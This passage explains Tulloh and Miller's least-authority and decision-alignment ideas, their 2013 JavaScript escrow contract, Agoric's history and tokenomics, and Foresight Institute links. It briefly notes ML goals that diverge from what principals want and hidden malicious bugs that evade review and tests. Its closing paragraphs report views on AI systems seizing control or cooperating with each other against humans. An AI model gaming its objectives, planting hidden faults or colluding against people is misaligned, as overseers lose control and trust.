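The other limitation they admitted is the trusted computing base, the part of a system whose failure endangers everything else. It includes the core of the operating system and the people who administer it. For Doug it also includes CapDesk, which needs all his authority to share it out among his applications. In the invented office, suppose one attack in 50 breaks the operating system and exposes all 10,000 files, while the other 49 expose 25 each. The average is then about 225 files, nine times the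 25 expected from the four limits alone, so most of the remaining danger lies in the trusted base.

Some programs are also dangerous even when they have only the authority they need to work. An email program needs access to private messages and a way to send them out, and Miller and colleagues called it the worst case they had found among the programs that ordinary people use.

### Would people put up with it?

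In *No magic bullet for security* (2005), Jon Udell raised a practical objection. An introduction to E had described what would happen if someone opened an email attachment containing the Melissa virus. The attachment would need the user's permission to read the address book and then to connect to the internet, at which point any sensible person would refuse. Udell thought people wouldn't want to answer such requests, just as they didn't want to deal with ZoneAlarm, a personal firewall. He saw no way to avoid "sweating the details forever" if people had to give software broad powers.

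This is a stronger objection to the Melissa example than to *The Structure of Authority*, which also tries to avoid such questions by having people grant authority through choices they already make. In Polaris, when a user clicked on "File Open", Polaris showed the list of files instead of letting the application do it. When the user picked a file, Polaris treated the choice as permission and gave the application access to that file without asking a security question.

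However, some programs need more authority than users grant by choosing files. A backup program has to read every file, and nobody wants to pick them one by one. Miller and colleagues accepted that users would have to set some rights in advance, such as an email program's access to its mail server. People can also pick the wrong file or trust a program they shouldn't. Udell was right that some details would remain, though far fewer than the Melissa example suggests.

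### Getting others to do what you want

Miller and Tulloh later made least authority one part of a broader framework in *The Elements of Decision Alignment* (2016). Economists call someone who makes a request a principal and whoever carries it out an agent. The principal-agent problem is that the agent may have other aims and knows things the principal doesn't. Miller and Tulloh noted that programmers face a similar problem when one object makes a request of another, but that the two fields share hardly any terms. Economists mostly worry about agents who misbehave on purpose, while programmers, apart from security specialists, mostly worry about accidents.

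Economists usually respond by designing incentives. Miller and Tulloh used the term "decision alignment" for all the ways a principal can make an agent's decisions more likely to suit the principal. Miller and Tulloh (2017) set out six of these ways in a talk of the same title at the University of California, Irvine, using parcel delivery as an example. Their slides label Miller "cs" and Tulloh "econ", which is the closest thing on record to an account of who contributed what.

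| What the principal can do | Sending a parcel | Using another program |
|---|---|---|
| Select the agent | Choose a courier with a good reputation | Use code from a trusted developer |
| Inspect how it works | Usually impossible for the sender | Review or verify the code |
| Allow actions | Hand over the parcel | Give access to particular objects |
| Explain the request | Give an address and instructions | Use a clear interface |
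| Reward cooperation | Pay the courier | Set prices, or a goal for a machine-learning system |
| Monitor the effects | Track the parcel and rate the courier | Test the program and report bugs |

Miller and Tulloh were most interested in combining these methods, because each can make up for weaknesses in another. The prices that guide people and the numerical goals given to machine-learning systems may both only roughly reflect what the principal wants. An agent may therefore gain by doing something that harms the principal, and removing every such temptation with incentives alone can be expensive.

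Restricting what the agent can do may be cheaper. If a woman sends her father cash by courier, the courier can lose it or steal it. If she sends a cheque made out to her father, the courier can still lose it but has little to gain by stealing it. Payment on delivery then gives the courier a reason to take care. Miller and Tulloh called this kind of compromise "practical POLA", short for the principle of least authority. It leaves the agent able to do some harm but removes the actions that would harm the principal and benefit the agent. They thought people often rejected the principle because they took "least" literally and concluded, correctly, that perfection was too hard.

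This works best when the principal can guess what the agent wants. A thief has no use for the father's cheque, but someone who only wants to cause trouble can still tear it up. Likewise, an attacker may only want to destroy data, so a program can be dangerous even if nobody can profit from misusing it.

Inspection and monitoring can also work together. For a 2007 dissertation, Ka-Ping Yee wrote about 400 lines of deliberately simple code for a voting machine. Reviewers, including Miller, searched it for three malicious bugs, and none of them found all three. Testing can catch some of what reviewers miss. A loop that runs once too often looks fine to a reader but fails when tested with a very small number. Code that misbehaves only when it meets the number 72374928 will pass ordinary tests, but a reviewer will question why the number is there. To get past both checks, a dishonest programmer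 would have to write a bug that looks innocent and passes the tests. Miller and Tulloh considered this harder, though they did not measure how much harder.

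## What did Tulloh help to build at Agoric, and what is the link with the Foresight Institute?

Tulloh and Miller had compared encapsulated objects to property. In 2013, when Miller was at Google, they published *Distributed Electronic Rights in JavaScript* with Tom Van Cutsem, a computer scientist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. In it, they turned that comparison into code for a contract that lets two people trade without trusting each other.

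They wanted people without special training to be able to write smart contracts and read one another's. Legal contracts are often ambiguous, differ between countries and need expensive lawyers. If only specialists could write smart contracts, people would just be paying different experts. The three therefore chose JavaScript, the language of web pages, which many amateur programmers already knew. They expected smart contracts to cover only small, automatic arrangements that are not worth a lawyer's time, rather than to replace legal contracts.

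### Holding a right as an object

In the object-capability model, a reference to an object gives its holder the right to make the requests that the object accepts. A programming language can make references impossible to forge on a single computer but not between computers, so Miller and colleagues used web addresses containing long random strings. Nobody can realistically guess such an address, so people can learn it only from someone who already has it.

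They compared this with private law. Property law settles who first acquires a right, contract law governs how people transfer it, and tort law protects it from interference. In a program, the rules for creating objects, the rules for passing messages, and encapsulation do these three jobs, respectively.

Someone who sells a car no longer has it, but when Alice sends Bob a reference, she keeps a copy, so both can use the object. Sharing is easy on a computer and exclusive ownership is hard, while the opposite is true of physical things. A plain reference therefore can't serve as money, because Bob won't consider himself paid while Alice can still spend the same dollars.

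Miller and colleagues solved this with a bank that holds each customer's money in an object called a purse. Suppose Alice wants to buy something from Bob for $10. She asks for a new purse, moves $10 into it and sends Bob a reference to it. Bob can't yet tell whether the purse is real, or whether Alice will empty it before he can use it, so he asks the bank to move the $10 into his own purse. The bank looks up Alice's new purse in a private table of genuine ones and checks that it holds enough. It moves the money only if both checks pass, and Bob then knows that he alone controls the $10.

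### Swapping $10 for seven shares

This payment protects Bob but not Alice, who has to pay before she receives anything. An escrow agent can protect both of them by holding what each has offered until the trade can go through. In the 2013 example, Alice wants to exchange $10 for seven of Bob's shares. They both trust the bank, a second issuer that keeps track of the shares, and the escrow agent, which is a program. The exchange works as follows:

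1. Alice puts $10 into a new purse and creates an empty one for shares. She gives the agent references to both and asks for seven shares. Bob sets up a purse with his shares and an empty one for money, and asks for $10.
2. The agent creates one escrow purse for money and another for shares, and tries to move Alice's $10 and Bob's seven shares into them.
3. If both deposits succeed, the agent moves the money to Bob's purse and the shares to Alice's.
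4. If either deposit fails, or if Alice or Bob cancels before both have succeeded, the agent returns whatever it is holding.

Creating the escrow purse for money is hard because the agent has no prior knowledge of the bank. If it used Alice's purse to make a new one, Alice could supply a fake that reported receiving $10 when no money had moved, and get the shares for free. If it used Bob's, he could supply a purse he controlled and steal the $10. All genuine purses for one currency at one bank share the same purse-making function, so the agent checks that Alice's and Bob's purses lead to the same function and uses that to create the escrow purse. It doesn't need to know whether the money is worth anything, since Alice and Bob have already agreed to accept it.

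Alice must also be able to cancel if Bob's side never responds, or her $10 could stay in escrow indefinitely. The agent acts on whichever happens first, both deposits being completed or a cancellation. The program treats every message on the cancellation channel as a refusal. Otherwise, Alice could send a message meaning "success" through that channel, and the agent might hand over Bob's shares before she had deposited anything.

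All this takes 42 lines of JavaScript, 20 for the money and 22 for the exchange. The example assumes that the bank, the share issuer and the agent behave honestly, and Miller and colleagues acknowledged that a full analysis would have to consider every combination of dishonest parties. The exchange also works only if programs can move both assets. If Bob were selling a bicycle, the agent could not check whether it had arrived. Alice can still make a bad bargain, since the contract guarantees her seven shares but not that they will be worth $10.

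People who negotiate an unusual contract are unlikely to find an agent that specialises in it. For them, Miller and colleagues wrote a contract host, a program that can run any contract. If Bob wants to make a contract with Alice, he sends the host the contract's code and receives a single-use token for each side. He passes one to Alice with a copy of the code. Alice doesn't trust Bob, so she sends the token and the code to the host, which lets her take part only if the code matches what Bob submitted. She and Bob then have to trust the host only to run that code honestly.

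That still requires a lot of trust in whoever owns the machine. Lavoie, Baetjer and Tulloh raised the same problem in "High-Tech Hayekians". A blockchain reduces the trust required by having many independent computers run the same contract and agree on the result, so no single owner can change it.

### The founding of Agoric

Agoric (2018) announced on 20 May 2018 that it had completed its first round of funding, and named its founders as Miller, Dean Tribble, Brian Warner and Tulloh. Warner had co-founded Tahoe-LAFS, a system for storing files securely across many computers, and had co-written a security review of the Ethereum blockchain. The funding came from the technology investor Naval Ravikant, the cryptocurrency investment firm Polychain Capital, and the Zcash Company, which developed a cryptocurrency designed for privacy.

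The Zcash Company named the same four founders in its own announcement. Its chief executive, Zooko Wilcox, praised them as pioneers of secure programming and said that some were his friends and mentors. Agoric's first backers therefore included someone who knew the founders' work well but was hardly a neutral judge of it.

Tribble had earlier founded Agorics, a company with almost the same name as Tulloh's university group. It built an information system for the broker Charles Schwab's active traders and an electronic contract system for Sun's research laboratories. Tulloh's biographies mention no work at Agorics.

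### Why JavaScript?

Agoric built a blockchain for contracts written in JavaScript. Tribble (2021) put the number of JavaScript programmers at more than ten million in *Agoric Token and Crypto Economy White Paper*. In an interview for Blockworks' *Cosmos Developer To Offer a Stablecoin Built for the Interchain*, he said there were 17 million, and only 6,000 programmers who could write Solidity, the main language for contracts on Ethereum. The comparison overstates Agoric's advantage, because someone who can program a web page doesn't necessarily know how to design a loan or an auction.

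Tribble also wanted smart contract programmers to reuse one another's work. About 97% of the code in a modern web application comes from ready-made packages, according to the white paper, and by June 2021 programmers were downloading packages from the largest JavaScript registry more than a billion times a day. Reusing packages saves a lot of work, but any of them may contain a bug or malicious code. Agoric's version of the language, Hardened JavaScript, applies the object-capability model to these packages. For example, a package that formats dates can't take the user's money because it has no reference to it.

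Zoe, Agoric's framework for writing contracts, turned the escrow program of 2013 into a general service. Users tell Zoe what they are offering and what they want in return. Zoe holds the assets while the contract runs, and makes sure that users either get what they wanted or get back what they offered. Agoric calls this "offer safety". It protects Alice even if the contract contains a mistake, but only on the terms she has stated. If she offers $10 for at least one share, a contract that gives her one share and keeps the rest has met her terms.

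The computers that run Agoric's blockchain, called validators, put up BLD tokens as a deposit, or stake. A validator that signs two conflicting versions of events loses part of its stake. The underlying software, Tendermint, gives correct results as long as dishonest validators control less than a third of the total stake, so Alice and Bob still have to trust that most of the network is honest.

### Tulloh as Agoric's economist

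The work at Agoric that bears Tulloh's name is about the economics of stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep a steady price, usually one US dollar. Agoric dates his talk on the subject to 18 November 2020 and lists his essay on it under 15 January 2021.

Tulloh's *The Role of a Stable, Local Currency* introduced stablecoins to general readers and described them as a building block of decentralised finance, in which programs handle lending and trading without a bank. If a token can lose a tenth of its value overnight, shops that price goods in it have to keep changing their prices, and borrowers can't tell how much they will really owe. Agoric wanted a stable local currency to reduce the cost of doing business on its network.

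In the design Tribble published in 2021, this currency was called RUN. People could borrow it by depositing other digital assets as collateral. Suppose the rules required $150 of collateral for every 100 RUN. If the collateral fell below $150, the system would sell it automatically to cover the loan. If RUN slipped to 98 cents, borrowers could buy it at that price to repay their debts at a dollar per RUN, and their buying would push the price back up. The main danger is a sudden crash, in which the collateral may lose value faster than the system can sell it.

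As the company's economist, Tulloh may well have helped to design RUN, but no source confirms it. The white paper is under Tribble's name and thanks four economic advisers from RMIT University in Australia, including Jason Potts, who later wrote with Tulloh about institutions. It doesn't mention Tulloh, but a company wouldn't normally thank a founder as an outside adviser.

The Agorics Project once proposed to simulate how traders settle on a form of money by themselves, as Menger had described. Agoric instead designed a currency and then had to persuade people to use it. The currency, by then called IST, lasted until July 2025. Agoric's *Public Comment Request* (2025) attributes its closure to changes in demand for stable tokens.

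### Agoric in 2025 and 2026

Agoric's plan to attract millions of JavaScript programmers did not succeed. In a 2025 open letter, Agoric told its users that relying on outside developers had proved "too long and indirect" a way to reach customers, and that it would build its own product. During that year's discussion about replacing IST, someone wrote on the Agoric forum that they were "very much not expecting developers" to build on the network for the time being.

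The new product is Ymax, which helps people invest digital assets across several blockchains. Agoric's *2025/2026 Roadmap Update posted*, from October 2025, describes it as the first application built on "orchestration". Orchestration lets a contract on Agoric's network send an instruction to another blockchain, wait for the response and then carry on. Like the escrow program of 2013, it uses promises, which are placeholders for results that haven't arrived yet.

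In December 2025 Agoric proposed new rules for paying for this. Users would pay a small "postage" fee for each message, and the contracts would pay for the rest in BLD. An instruction to lend money through a service on another blockchain cost less than a cent to run on Agoric and about 18 cents to carry out on the other blockchain. Agoric suggested charging a commission on those outside costs, for example 10%, which would bring in 1.8 cents each time.

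One reader asked why this would raise the value of BLD. A contract would have to buy BLD to pay the 18 cents, but the system would immediately sell that BLD for whatever token the other blockchain accepts, so only the commission would add to demand. Another participant proposed destroying all the BLD collected in postage and commissions until the amount destroyed exceeded the amount the network issued, which was about 5% of the supply a year at the time.

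Offsetting the new tokens with commissions alone would take a lot of business. In the Agoric forum thread *BLD Tokenomics Litepaper is now live*, from the first half of 2026, a member put the price of BLD at about $0.004, with nearly 700 million tokens in circulation and more than a billion in total. By these unofficial figures, the tokens in circulation would be worth about $2.8 million. Issuing 5% of a billion tokens a year would add 50 million, worth $200,000 at that price. At 1.8 cents per operation, commissions would match that amount only with about 11 million outside operations a year, or 30,000 a day.

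The network was still running in 2026, and the Agoric forum lists an upgrade on 26 May. In June, Agoric's *Who We Are* put the company's staff at about 20 and listed Tribble as chief executive and Miller as chief scientist, but did not list Warner or Tulloh. Tulloh was also missing from the team page in March. However, the June page offers only "a glimpse" of the staff, and Liberty Fund's undated biography still calls Tulloh Agoric's economist. No source says whether Tulloh has left.

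### The Foresight Institute

The Foresight Institute is a non-profit organisation in California that supports research on emerging technologies. It is linked to Agoric mainly through Tulloh's co-founders. Miller is a senior fellow there, and the institute's *People / Dean Tribble* lists Tribble as a director. It also has a recording of Tribble speaking on smart contracts and AI at a 2024 workshop of the institute's Intelligent Cooperation programme, which looks at how technology can help people and AI systems cooperate. Miller and Tribble were also guests on The Foresight Institute Podcast, in an episode on the agoric approach to computing titled *Mark Miller & Dean Tribble*.

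Tulloh's known connection with the Foresight Institute is indirect, through Miller and the agoric papers that Miller wrote with Drexler, who co-founded the institute. There is no record of Tulloh holding a position at Foresight or speaking at one of its events. Tulloh also did not co-write *Gaming the Future* (2022), the book on voluntary cooperation that Miller wrote with Allison Duettmann and Christine Peterson of Foresight.

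Miller thinks the main danger of advanced AI is that one system or group will gain control over everyone else, and that the best protection is to divide power among many systems that keep one another in check, as a constitution divides it among branches of government. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superhuman AI to be fatal to humanity unless people stop its development, disagrees because he thinks sufficiently capable AI systems would cooperate with one another but not with humans.

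As far as the record shows, Tulloh has not publicly endorsed Miller's view. Their joint work on decision alignment favours combining several imperfect safeguards, but it deals with how a person can get a courier or a program to do a job properly, so someone could accept all of it and still agree with Yudkowsky about superhuman AI.
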